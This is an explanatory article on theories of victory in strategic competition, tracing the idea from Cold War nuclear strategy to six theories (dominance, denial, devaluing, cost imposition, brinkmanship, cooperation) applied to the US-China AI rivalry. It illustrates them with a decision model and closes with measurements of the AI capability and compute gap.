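# Theories of Victory in Strategic Competition, from Cold War Strategy to Advanced AI

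## What is a theory of victory?

A theory of victory explains why a course of action will bring about the outcome a side wants from a contest. The phrase comes from military strategy, where American strategists used it in the late 1970s to ask how a nuclear war could end on terms the United States could accept. Later writers applied it to regional wars against nuclear-armed powers and, more recently, to the debate over advanced AI. In that debate, the contest is a strategic competition, a sustained rivalry in which each side seeks its goals at least partly at the other's expense, usually without going to war. The United States and China compete in this way over AI, as do the companies that build the leading models.

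Most public argument about that competition is about who is ahead. A theory of victory explains how being ahead would lead to an outcome worth having. A September 2026 list gives six such theories for AI: cooperation, dominance, denial, devaluing, brinkmanship and cost imposition.

### Goals, strategies, plans and theories

*Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others* (Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) defines a theory of victory as a causal story about how to defeat an adversary. The three researchers, who have ties to RAND, an American policy research organisation, treat this story as the core of a larger strategy. To develop a theory of victory, a strategist identifies the conditions under which the enemy will stop fighting, then works out how to create them.

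The Falklands War of 1982, an example from Heim and colleagues, shows how a goal, a strategy, a plan and a theory of victory differ. Argentina had seized the islands, and Britain's goal was to get them back. Its strategy was to send a naval task force and land troops, rather than to bomb Argentine cities until the government gave way. The plan settled which ships sailed and where the troops came ashore. None of this explains why the war would end when Britain retook the islands, since Argentina could have fought on with its untouched mainland and much of its air force. According to Heim and colleagues, Argentina stopped because it realised that it could not hold the islands. Britain also did not require Argentina to renounce its claim to them, which presumably made stopping easier. This explanation of why Argentina would stop is the theory of victory, whether or not anyone in London phrased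 it that way at the time.

A commercial case works the same way. The Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It did so to drive adoption of its cloud services, according to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The goal is cloud revenue, the strategy is to give the models away, and the plan is a schedule of releases and licences. The theory of victory is presumably that developers who build on Qwen will find it easiest to rent Alibaba's computers to run it. The piece reports more than 700 million downloads and 180,000 derivative models. Those figures show that Alibaba succeeded in giving the models away, but they are little evidence of whether the theory is right, because developers can run a downloaded model on a competitor's cloud or on their own machine.

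A side can carry out its strategy exactly as intended and still have the wrong theory. *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, expresses a theory of victory as a template: if we do X, the target will respond with Y, because of Z. Strategists usually fill in X and Y but tend to leave out Z, the part that can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Reason for Victory* (2025), written for military officers, recommends stating the causal claim explicitly, looking for evidence against it as well as for it, and asking which competing theory would discredit it.

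Some writers see no need for a separate term. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, argues that a strategy already is a theory of success, since a proper strategy should explain why its actions will achieve its goals. That is hard to fault as a definition, but there is a practical argument for the separate term. Many documents called strategies contain no such explanation, and readers are more likely to ask for one if they have a name for it.

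### From nuclear war to regional war

The strategist Colin Gray, then at the Hudson Institute, set out the argument in his 1979 paper *Nuclear strategy: the case for a theory of victory*. Washington was debating SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear arms, and Gray thought the debate was skipping the basic question. American policy before a war rested on assured destruction, the threat to devastate the Soviet Union in return for an attack. If the Soviet Union attacked anyway, the president would have to surrender or respond without a clear strategy. Gray's deeper complaint was that a government with no picture of how the war should end, or of the balance of power afterwards, has no grounds for choosing one set of targets or weapons over another.

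The following year Gray and Keith Payne published an article called "Victory Is Possible", and the phrase got a bad reputation that it has not entirely lost. Many people took it to mean that the United States could fight an all-out nuclear war and come out ahead. President Kennedy had already given the standard answer during the Cuban missile crisis, when he said that the fruits of such a victory would be ashes in our mouth. But that answer doesn't settle Gray's question about war aims, because the question applies just as well to a limited war or a rivalry without fighting.

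Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, wrote *Theory of Victory* (2008) during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and wanted to know why a country so good at battles kept getting poor results from them. The title is slightly misleading today because Bartholomees meant a general theory of what winning is. The paper set aside a colleague's work as being about "winning specific contests against specific enemies", which is now the main sense of the term.

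Bartholomees's main claim is that victory in war is an assessment, not a fact. Casualties and captured ground matter because they affect how people judge the political situation afterwards. One side's result is therefore partly independent of the other's. At the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Israel had cut off one of Egypt's two attacking armies and could have destroyed it. But Egyptian troops had crossed the Suez Canal and stood up to the Israelis, so President Sadat could persuasively claim victory at home, and Bartholomees credits that claim with making the later peace possible. Bartholomees also ranks outcomes on a scale from defeat through losing, not winning, tying, not losing and winning, up to victory. Winning means getting some of what one wanted, while victory means a nearly total result that settles the underlying dispute. Most of what people call victory in AI would count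 as winning on this scale.

Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who directs a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, applied the term to nuclear-armed rivals again in a 2015 book on American nuclear policy. Three years later, a commission on American defence strategy found that Pentagon leaders struggled to explain how they would defeat a major power if deterrence failed. Gray had raised the same question nearly forty years earlier. The finding prompted Roberts to develop the idea at length in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (Roberts, 2020). He starts from a dictionary definition, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy", but also requires an explicit chain of reasoning that connects a side's aims, actions and tools and that wargames and hostile reviewers can test.

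Roberts adds a comparison between the two sides, labelled Red and Blue as in wargames. Russia and China roughly share a Red theory, and Roberts argues that the United States and its allies (Blue) have no equivalent. If war looks inevitable, Red moves first and presents a fait accompli, such as a piece of seized territory. It then tries to separate America's allies from one another and from Washington, so that the United States must fight alone or not at all. If American forces come anyway, Red attacks them and the allies that host them to make intervention more damaging. In an extreme case, it makes a limited strike on the American homeland. The theory rests on three judgements about how the two sides differ. First, the stakes are higher for Red, on its own borders, than for the United States, so Red's threats to escalate are more believable. Second, Red can hit American forces and allies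 in the region from its own territory, whereas American strikes on that territory would look to Red like escalation. Third, as Russian and Chinese experts tend to see it, authoritarian governments decide quickly and can disregard public opposition, while democracies become paralysed. The theory requires Red to change minds in Washington and allied capitals, but not to defeat the American armed forces.

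Roberts reconstructed this picture from published Russian and Chinese writing and years of conversations with experts, and acknowledges that neither government has set it all out in one official document. Blue's theory of victory remains less developed. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Potter, Buchanan and Wesson, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper in which Roberts reports that wargames have so far found little agreement among experts on how to make an adversary hold back once a war has begun.

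### Brute force and coercion

The Red theory works by influencing the other side's decisions, which can be described using the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force means taking or securing something without needing the rival's consent, as when a state steals a copy of a rival's AI model. Coercion means getting a rival that could still resist to choose not to, as when a state persuades a rival to abandon a training run it could have finished.

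Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to prevent an act, and compellence, a word Schelling coined, aims to stop or reverse one. Someone who deters can say what will happen if the other side crosses a line and then wait, for years if need be. Someone who compels usually has to start doing something unpleasant and keep doing it until the other side acts, and has to set a deadline so that the other side can't put off complying forever. Giving in to compellence is also publicly visible, while a party that has been deterred can always claim it never meant to act.

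Either form needs assurance, which is a credible promise that pressure will stop, or that harm will not follow, if the rival complies. "One more step and I shoot" only works on someone who believes they won't be shot if they stand still. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists assurance among Schelling's conditions for a working threat. The coercer must also communicate the threat clearly, make it believable, and aim it at something the adversary values. These conditions are in tension. Heim and colleagues point out that attacks designed to cause the most pain may convince a government that it is fighting for its survival, which leaves it no reason to give in.

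How sharp is the line between brute force and coercion? Bartholomees takes a formula from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz,

R = M × W,

where R is the enemy's power of resistance, M the total means at its disposal and W the strength of its will. Driving either factor to zero ends the resistance. Brute force works on M and coercion on W. But Bartholomees doubts that anyone can get M all the way to zero, since there will always be one more soldier with a knife, and concludes that victory in war is about breaking will. If so, even the defeat of Germany in 1945, which Heim and colleagues give as a model of brute force, ended with a decision by Germans to surrender. The distinction still seems worth keeping as one of degree. By May 1945 very little hung on what the German government chose, whereas in the Falklands nearly everything after the islands fell hung on what Argentina chose.

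### Five theories for a war, six for AI

In a February 2024 report by the same three researchers, RAND applied this vocabulary to the problem of how the United States could win a limited war with China over Taiwan without catastrophic escalation. In a talk on the report, *U.S. Military Theories of Victory for a War with the People's Republic of China*, Heim and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) explained that dominance, which leaves the opponent physically unable to fight on, is the only one of the five theories on RAND's list that does not rely on coercion. The other four assume an opponent that weighs costs against benefits, and each changes a different part of that calculation. Denial lowers the opponent's chance of success, devaluing lowers the worth of the prize, cost imposition makes it more costly to continue, and brinkmanship raises the risk of a disaster for both sides.

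The ideas in Heim and colleagues' list of five predate it. Slides on defence strategy by CNA (2021), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, had already treated wartime brinkmanship and cost imposition as separate logics and associated both with the political scientist Robert Powell. Heim and colleagues say that they drew on existing research on strategy and coercion. They also claim that the five are universal to all countries and all conflicts. Their analysis covers only the military side of one war over one island (where they prefer denial), so the claim rests more on the logic of the categories than on a survey of cases.

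The AI list comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, which Andrew Lohn wrote in September 2026, starts by observing that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. Lohn puts two stages between the technology and the benefit. AI first has to provide a specific competitive advantage, and then somebody needs a theory of how that advantage leads to triumph despite the adversary's efforts to prevent it. Failure at either stage can prevent the benefit, so the gap between winning the AI race and benefiting from it is like the one Bartholomees describes between winning battles and winning wars.

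Lohn's six categories are RAND's five plus cooperation, the search for arrangements that leave both sides better off. The omission makes sense for RAND, which took as given a war that China had started and asked how to stop it. CSET covers diplomacy and business as well as armed conflict, and in those fields a deal with a rival is a common way to get what one wants. Including cooperation does stretch the meaning of "victory", since someone who succeeds by cooperating has not overcome anyone.

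People who work on AI governance use the term still more broadly. For many of them, a theory of victory is a route to a world in which AI no longer threatens humanity's survival, and the opponent is that danger rather than another country. In the discussion under *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader compares two such routes. One is an "AI Leviathan", roughly a single controlled system strong enough to keep dangerous ones from appearing. The other is defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than threatening ones. The reader wants people to drop defensive acceleration, arguing that work on it gets in the way of an AI Leviathan. This sense of the term can conflict with the competitive one, since a country might beat its rival to advanced AI and leave everyone, itself included, less safe.

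### The objection to "victory"

Many strategists dislike the word "victory". They argue that wars end but rivalries between great powers mostly don't, and that a government in an open-ended rivalry can only advance its interests while keeping the sacrifices acceptable. In their view, talk of victory does harm because it encourages leaders to look for an end point and take risks to reach it. The objection has particular force in AI. The Cipher Brief argues that AI is a continuous technology with no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one, and estimates the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months. If there is no such threshold, that lead is not yet a victory.

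Roberts concedes that "theory of success" may be the better phrase for rivalry short of war, which has no decisive battle, and reserves "victory" for armed conflict with an adversary that has itself defined the contest as zero-sum. Roberts also cites a milder meaning of winning from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling wrote that pure conflict is a special case, and that to win is to gain by the measure of one's own values, which need not involve doing better than the adversary. In that sense, a stable coexistence that both sides can live with may count as a win for each.

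A strategy needs a causal account whether or not its goal is called victory. The diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that if the United States patiently contained Soviet expansion, the Soviet system would mellow or break up because of its existing internal weaknesses. His argument includes an action, an expected result and a reason, but no decisive battle or date. An official who wants only to advance American interests in AI without giving up too much still has to explain why a particular export control or subsidy will change what China does, and what evidence would show that it hasn't.

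## How do the six theories differ?

Dominance takes away the rival's ability to decide whether to keep competing, while cooperation and the four coercive theories each change a different part of that decision.

### Six definitions

To see how the definitions differ, suppose a country wants its rival to give up a programme to build the world's most capable AI system.

Dominance means removing the rival's ability to go on competing. A country might destroy its rival's data centres and chip factories, leaving the rival no programme to give up. Heim and colleagues cite the American defeat of Iraq in 2003, and note that this kind of victory can bring far-reaching terms such as a change of government. CSET defines dominance more loosely, as a stronger competitor enforcing its will on a weaker one that has little recourse. This definition also covers some cases of coercion, because the weaker side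 may give in rather than use the recourse it has. The stricter definition avoids this confusion but makes dominance rare.

Denial means convincing the rival that it cannot achieve its objective, by making success unlikely. The country might cut off the rival's supply of advanced chips, so that the rival's programme falls behind and its leaders see no way to catch up. CSET counts American export controls and the protection of intellectual property as denial. In Heim and colleagues' Taiwan scenario, the United States destroys the ships and aircraft that China needs to carry troops to the island and supply them there. China might have sacrificed a great deal for Taiwan while it seemed within reach. Denial is supposed to teach its leaders that they would not gain the island even if they made that sacrifice.

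Devaluing means reducing what the rival would gain by achieving its objective. The country might give away its own best model, so that the rival would earn little money or prestige from a slightly better one, even if its programme met every technical target.

Cost imposition means making it so damaging for the rival to continue that it either stops or weakens itself by going on. The country might put tariffs on the rival's other exports until the programme ends. Against China, Heim and colleagues consider a blockade of seaborne trade and air attacks on war industry. Such measures could work even while Chinese troops were still getting ashore, because they put pressure on China through the harm they cause, not by reducing the invasion's chance of success. If the rival never stops, a side that mainly wants it to be poorer can still be content, because continuing weakens the rival.

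Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk of disaster, expecting the rival to give way first. The country might threaten to sabotage the data centres and put its forces on alert, knowing that the crisis could slide into a war neither government wants. Unlike a cost, which the rival bears as it goes along, the disaster may never happen. The danger also falls on the side that creates it, so the outcome depends heavily on how much risk each side can bear.

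In cooperation, a country reaches its goal through an arrangement that its rival also prefers to continued rivalry. The country might offer access to its own systems or accept limits on both sides' programmes. CSET's examples are supply chains spread across partners and rewards that many parties share. The rival stops competing because it prefers the deal, even though competing is as attractive as before.

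### A model of the rival's decision

The inequality below illustrates RAND's point that coercion works on costs and benefits. It is not RAND's own, and it leaves out a good deal. The rival continues if

pV − C − qD > S,

where

- p is the rival's chance of success,
- V is the value it places on its goal,
- C is the cost of continuing,
- q is the chance of a disaster,
- D is what the rival would lose in a disaster, and
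- S is the value of stopping.

The left side is what the rival expects from continuing. S includes any reward for complying, minus the humiliation of giving in and whatever the rival fears will happen to it afterwards.

If p = 0.6, V = 100, C = 20, q = 0.05, D = 200 and S = 10, on an arbitrary scale, then continuing is worth pV − C − qD = 60 − 20 − 10 = 30. This is more than S, so the rival continues. Any one of the changes in the table would make it stop.

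| Theory | What changes | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing | 30 | 10 |
| Denial | p falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Devaluing | V falls from 100 to 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Cost imposition | C rises from 20 to 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Brinkmanship | q rises from 0.05 to 0.16 | 8 | 10 |
| Cooperation | S rises from 10 to 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Dominance | The rival can no longer continue | No choice left | No choice left |

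Smaller changes can work in combination. If p falls to 0.5, C rises to 25 and S rises to 17, continuing is worth 15 and the rival stops, although none of the three changes would have been enough alone.

Because p multiplies V, a rival that cares more about its goal is harder to influence. If V doubles to 200, continuing is worth 90. Cost imposition would have to raise C from 20 to 100, where 40 was enough before, and denial would have to lower p to 0.2 instead of 0.4.

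Denial also depends on costs that nobody set out to impose. At the starting values, the rival will tolerate any C below 40. Once p has dropped to 0.3, it will tolerate only a C below 10, and C is already 20, so it stops. Heim and colleagues use this logic to argue that China would face strong pressure to end a failing invasion even if the United States made no special effort to hurt it, because war is expensive anyway. But if continuing has no cost or risk, a rival with p = 0.3 keeps trying, because it expects 30 from going on and only 10 from stopping. Denial should therefore work less well where trying is cheap, as it may be for a company that keeps a small research team on a project that is unlikely to succeed.

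When harm is threatened and the rival is not yet suffering it, C depends on how likely the rival thinks the coercer is to carry out the threat. Suppose the coercer threatens harm worth 50. If the rival puts the chance at 30 per cent, the threat adds 15 to C, continuing is still worth 15, and the rival goes on. At 60 per cent, the threat adds 30, continuing is worth nothing, and the rival stops. In *Coercing Fluently*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2022) says a threat needs credibility and capability. Credibility means the rival must believe that carrying out the threat would be rational for the coercer, and capability means the threat must leave the rival worse off than if it had not acted.

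S is easy to neglect because pressure doesn't act on it directly. Suppose the rival comes to believe that giving in will only invite further demands, and S falls from 10 to −10. All four coercive changes in the table now fail, since continuing is worth at least 0 in each case. Pfaff observes that this fear can make a state resist even a trivial demand. It is also one reason Heim and colleagues advise the United States to define its war aims narrowly, for instance as preserving Taiwan's de facto independence without a formal settlement.

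If S is negative, a rival may continue even when continuing also has a negative value. If C were 60, continuing would be worth −10, but a government that valued withdrawal at −20 would carry on. Pfaff calls this a quagmire, in which winning is no longer worth the cost of the conflict but pulling out would be worse than staying in.

### How much effort each change takes

The table is not a ranking, because halving a rival's chance of success may be far harder or far easier than doubling its costs. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) analyzes one version of this problem, in which a defender divides a fixed military budget between denial, which lowers an attacker's chance of winning, and punishment, which raises the attacker's cost of fighting. The attacker does not attack if the probability of winning times the benefit of winning, minus the cost of fighting, is less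 than the payoff from the status quo. This condition is nearly the same as the inequality above, but it has no separate term for disaster.

The defender's chance of winning in that model is

dᵏ / (dᵏ + aᵏ),

where d and a are the forces that the defender and the attacker have for fighting each other, and k is a number above 1 that gives the stronger side a disproportionate advantage. Nakao plots an example with k = 3 and a = 2. With no defending forces the attacker is certain to win. One unit of defence brings the attacker's chance down only to 0.89, a second brings it to 0.5, a third to 0.23 and a fourth to 0.11. Denial therefore buys little at first, then a lot, then little again, while each unit of punishment adds the same cost.

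It follows that a weak defender should spend everything on punishment and an evenly matched one everything on denial. A much stronger defender should hold denial at a fixed level and put the rest into punishment. Nakao matches these cases to North Korea, to Germany, Italy and Japan, and to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The matches are suggestive, but they illustrate the model without testing it. Germany and Japan, for example, are protected by American nuclear weapons, and Nakao acknowledges that a two-party model cannot include allies. The result also depends on the assumption that punishment never has diminishing returns, which seems doubtful once an attacker has lost most of what it values.

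### Snyder's two categories and Pape's four

Nakao's two strategies come from Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist who distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a 1959 paper and a 1961 book. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* explains the distinction through the problem NATO faced in Europe. Denial meant having enough forces on the ground to keep the Soviet Union from taking territory, while punishment meant threatening nuclear retaliation if it tried.

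Yamashita, a colonel who directs a Japanese air force research centre, draws on Snyder to compare how the two threats look to an attacker. The attacker can be fairly sure that the defending troops will fight, and can estimate the limited damage they will do. Nuclear retaliation would do vastly more damage, but the attacker will find the amount hard to calculate and may doubt that the defender will retaliate at all, since doing so would invite the same in return. In the model, the threat of punishment is therefore a large harm multiplied by a small and uncertain probability.

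Yamashita also gives a formula from the political scientist Alexander George. With r for the chance that the defender responds, deterrence is likely to succeed when

r(C + R) > (1 − r)B,

where C is the attacker's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B the benefit of the attack. If C + R and B are equal, the attacker holds back once it thinks a response more likely than not. The formula counts the benefit only when the defender does not respond, as if any response would make the attack fail. That fits denial well enough. It fits punishment less well, because an attacker could take the territory and suffer retaliation too, and the model above allows for this by keeping the chance of success separate from the costs.

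Snyder's denial corresponds to denial in the list of six, although Snyder was mostly concerned with preventing an attack and RAND with ending one. Punishment corresponds to cost imposition and includes part of brinkmanship, since a nuclear threat that would bring disaster on both sides works largely through risk. Neither of Snyder's categories covers devaluing or cooperation.

In a 1996 study of coercive bombing, the political scientist Robert Pape used four categories of strategy. Punishment raises the cost of resisting, usually by making civilians suffer. Risk raises the probability of suffering such costs. Denial lowers the probability that resistance will bring any benefit. Decapitation strikes leaders and the communications they depend on. The study also tested denial against punishment. Pape used an inequality closely related to the model above, in which a state concedes when the expected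 benefits of resistance fall below its expected costs.

Pape's punishment and denial strategies fit the list of six fairly easily, but his risk strategy is not quite brinkmanship. In a risk strategy, the coercer steps up bombing gradually and holds the worst attacks in reserve, so the danger falls mainly on the target and the coercer decides how fast it grows. In brinkmanship, both sides are in danger and neither fully controls what happens. Decapitation is a choice of target. Killing a government's leaders might hurt it, spoil its military plans or leave it unable to fight, so the same attack could serve cost imposition, denial or dominance.

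Pape left out devaluing on purpose. The disputes in the study were mostly about territory, and Pape argued that a coercer cannot change how much a nation values its land, at least not in the time a war allows. This is persuasive for a homeland but less obviously true of a technological lead, whose worth depends partly on what competitors offer and at what price. Pape was also sceptical of economic inducements, which seemed trivial compared with the interests at stake. Whether they would also be too small to secure cooperation in AI may depend on the contest, since the stakes might be commercial in one and existential in another.

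### Where the theories overlap

Accounts of RAND's work define devaluing differently. According to the published summary of the talk by Heim and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, devaluing convinces the opponent that achieving its objective "is not worth the costs". Potter and colleagues, describing the RAND report, write instead of devaluing the benefits of seizing Taiwan. The second definition is more useful because it gives devaluing a distinct effect, which is to lower V. The first doesn't distinguish devaluing from the other coercive theories, since a rival that gives up for any of the four coercive reasons has concluded that its objective is not worth the costs.

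The usual definition of cost imposition has the same problem. RAND's summary of its report, which the trade publication OODA Loop reproduces in *RAND Researchers Explore Scenarios for a U.S. Victory in a War*, defines military cost imposition as persuading the enemy that the costs of continuing outweigh the benefits. That is the condition for stopping, whether the costs have risen or the benefits have fallen. Definitions of brinkmanship also vary. In the summary of the talk it means showing a greater acceptance of risk than the opponent, while Potter and colleagues describe threats that drive up China's perceived costs. The arithmetic allows either description, since the rival subtracts qD just as it subtracts C. Brinkmanship is still worth separating from cost imposition because it exposes the coercer to the same disaster as the rival.

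Denial and devaluing are also easy to confuse, because both reduce pV. Heim and colleagues describe denial as reducing China's benefits from continuing the war, which out of context could be a definition of devaluing. They mean that China will not get the benefits, whereas under devaluing China gets them but they turn out to be small.

A single action often changes more than one term. As Yamashita notes, Snyder accepted that nobody could draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between punishment and denial. Sinking a troopship, for example, kills the people on board and makes an invasion less likely to succeed. *Denial vs. Punishment* (Nakao 2017) includes this overlap in a model of a war in which each side chooses in every period whether to attack the enemy's forces, attack what the enemy values, or surrender. An attack on forces may destroy a military unit and always inflicts some harm as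 well. An attack on what the enemy values inflicts more harm but cannot win a battle. In the model's equilibrium, denial mostly decides who wins, and punishment affects how long the war lasts. Evenly matched sides begin with denial, and a side that gets well ahead switches to punishment to hasten the surrender.

Planners sometimes mix theories deliberately. In 1980 the American joint staff doubted that it could stop a Soviet invasion of Iran, so it proposed striking Soviet targets elsewhere. Heim and colleagues write that the strikes were meant both to cause pain, which is cost imposition, and to raise the prospect of a wider war, which is brinkmanship. A senior Pentagon official asked the staff to specify "what escalation and where" would achieve American aims. The staff could not find targets that would change Soviet calculations without risking a world war.

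Export controls on AI chips are harder to classify, because the same rule can serve several theories. An official might expect the controls to keep China from matching the best American models (denial), to make China pay for a duplicate chip industry (cost imposition), or to leave it permanently unable to compete (dominance). The theories differ in why the official expects the policy to work and in what evidence would count against it. If Chinese developers match the best American models with poorer chips, denial has failed, but cost imposition may still be succeeding if they had to spend far more to do it.

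The controls also blur the line between coercion and brute force. A developer that cannot get chips cannot carry out a large training run, whether or not anyone in Beijing has changed their mind. This outcome fits CSET's definition of denial as preventing adversaries from achieving their goals, but it fits the definition based on convincing the rival only if the failure eventually leads the rival to give up. While the rival keeps looking for a way around the controls, they are holding it back but have not yet coerced it.

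Cooperation overlaps with the assurance that every coercive theory needs, since both concern the value of stopping (S). They differ in whether the offer would be enough without pressure. In the worked example, an arrangement has to be worth at least 30 to the rival to succeed alone. A promise not to make further demands might only keep S at 10, which is enough if denial has already reduced the value of continuing to 0.

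### The assumption of a calculating rival

The model assumes that the rival is a single decision-maker who knows all six numbers and acts on them. Pfaff, who uses game theory to study coercion, warns that models are rarely accurate enough for reliable prediction and that real actors are frequently irrational. Pfaff uses models to work out rules of thumb, and the inequality is best used the same way, to show which change a policy depends on rather than to predict that China will give way when some cost reaches 40.

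The rival acts on its own estimates, so if its true chance of success is 0.3 but its leaders think it is 0.6, they will continue. Keeping its best AI system secret may therefore help a country win the contest but make it harder to talk the rival out of competing, because denial requires the rival to know what it is up against. The coercer is usually guessing as well. In Nakao's 2019 model, the defender chooses its forces without knowing how much the attacker values the status quo, and war happens when the defender guesses wrong. In practice, the coercer's uncertainty is probably worse. Heim and colleagues point out that Beijing has good reasons to exaggerate what it would not tolerate, and that its leaders may not know beforehand how they would react.

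The terms can also move together. Pfaff argues that raising the cost of an action often raises the stakes, which makes the other side less willing to cooperate. Suppose cost imposition pushes C from 20 to 45 as planned, but the attack also makes the dispute a matter of national pride, raising V from 100 to 150. Continuing is now worth 35 to the rival, up from 30, so the pressure has made it more determined. Success can also raise the stakes. Heim and colleagues expect that China would fight harder to keep Taiwan than it would have fought to take it.

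The assumption of a single decision-maker may be the least realistic of all in AI, where companies build most of the systems and governments set many of the conditions. A chip embargo can make a project hopeless for the firm running it, while a government that wants the result can cover the firm's losses with subsidies. The coercer has then changed the firm's calculation, but the government decides whether the project continues.

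## What does a lead in AI give its holder?

An AI lead is the gap between two competitors in AI capability, computing power or use, and people often state it in months. The benefit of a lead depends heavily on the task. CSET considers eight types of competitive advantage that AI might provide and uses examples from fields such as chess, athletics and finance to illustrate how an advantage can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive.

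Depending on the contest, a lead in capability may be decisive, make no difference, or even do harm. A trading firm whose software reacts a thousandth of a second sooner than a competitor's can take nearly every trade that both want, so a tiny lead is decisive. In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so a superhuman player would do no better against a competent one. An army that relies on AI to recognise targets might end up worse off than one that doesn't, if the enemy learns to fool the software.

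CSET expects AI to be decisive in only a few applications. Bottlenecks elsewhere limit AI's effect, opponents find countermeasures, and the lead may be too small and short-lived to be decisive.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers usually measure the gap between models by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, finding the first American model that scored as well, and counting the months between them. On an index of many tests used by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. His analysis, which ran to December 2026, found that open-weight models lagged by roughly two to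 six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

The gap has probably narrowed, which explains part of the difference. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

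The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. On the day of its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, matched an Anthropic model that was 64 days old. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each one matches a two-month-old model on release day, its lag grows from two months to six before each release and averages four. Analysts could therefore correctly report a gap of two, four or six months.

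The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with current American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* found that self-reported scores run about five percentage points high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

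A single average also hides large differences between skills. In July 2026 Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 per cent on tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That same month Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had cut the gap to a few weeks. Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera* reported his claim alongside the model's strong general scores.

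The length of software task that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. At that rate, a model with a two-month lead can complete tasks 1.4 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks 3.4 times as long. Percentage gaps are less informative. The Stanford AI Index's much-quoted 2.7 per cent gap between American and Chinese models, reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), comes from a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 the American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464. On the standard formula for such ratings, people would have preferred the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

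The gap in computing power is much wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used that to infer the site's electrical power. It then estimated from Huawei's chip sales which chips were inside, and calculated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

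One pair of sites isn't enough to compare two countries, but national estimates also put the United States ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute estimated in October 2026 that China could use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including smuggled chips and rented foreign machines, and would have 8.8 million in 2027. These numbers are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.8 million in April 2026, with confidence only to within a factor of ten.

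The American lead shrinks to little more than two to one when measured by electricity. The United States has 56 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity and China has 24, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). But Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese chips for the same power, so a site using Chinese chips would have about 40 per cent of the computing capacity of an equally powered site using Nvidia's. China has another 50 gigawatts announced or under construction, though American export controls make it harder to equip those sites with good chips.

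It isn't clear that the United States leads in AI adoption. It ranked 24th in the world in the Stanford index of April 2026, with 28 per cent of people using AI, against 61 per cent in Singapore. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, though many robots use little AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among models, use of the top American and Chinese labs' models was about equal in May 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, American use rose by two-thirds in June and Chinese use tripled, which would make Chinese use about 1.8 times American use. These figures measure text processed rather than revenue, and Chinese models are far cheaper. OpenRouter also attracts customers who shop around, so it is a poor guide to companies that buy directly from one developer.

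### From a better model to power

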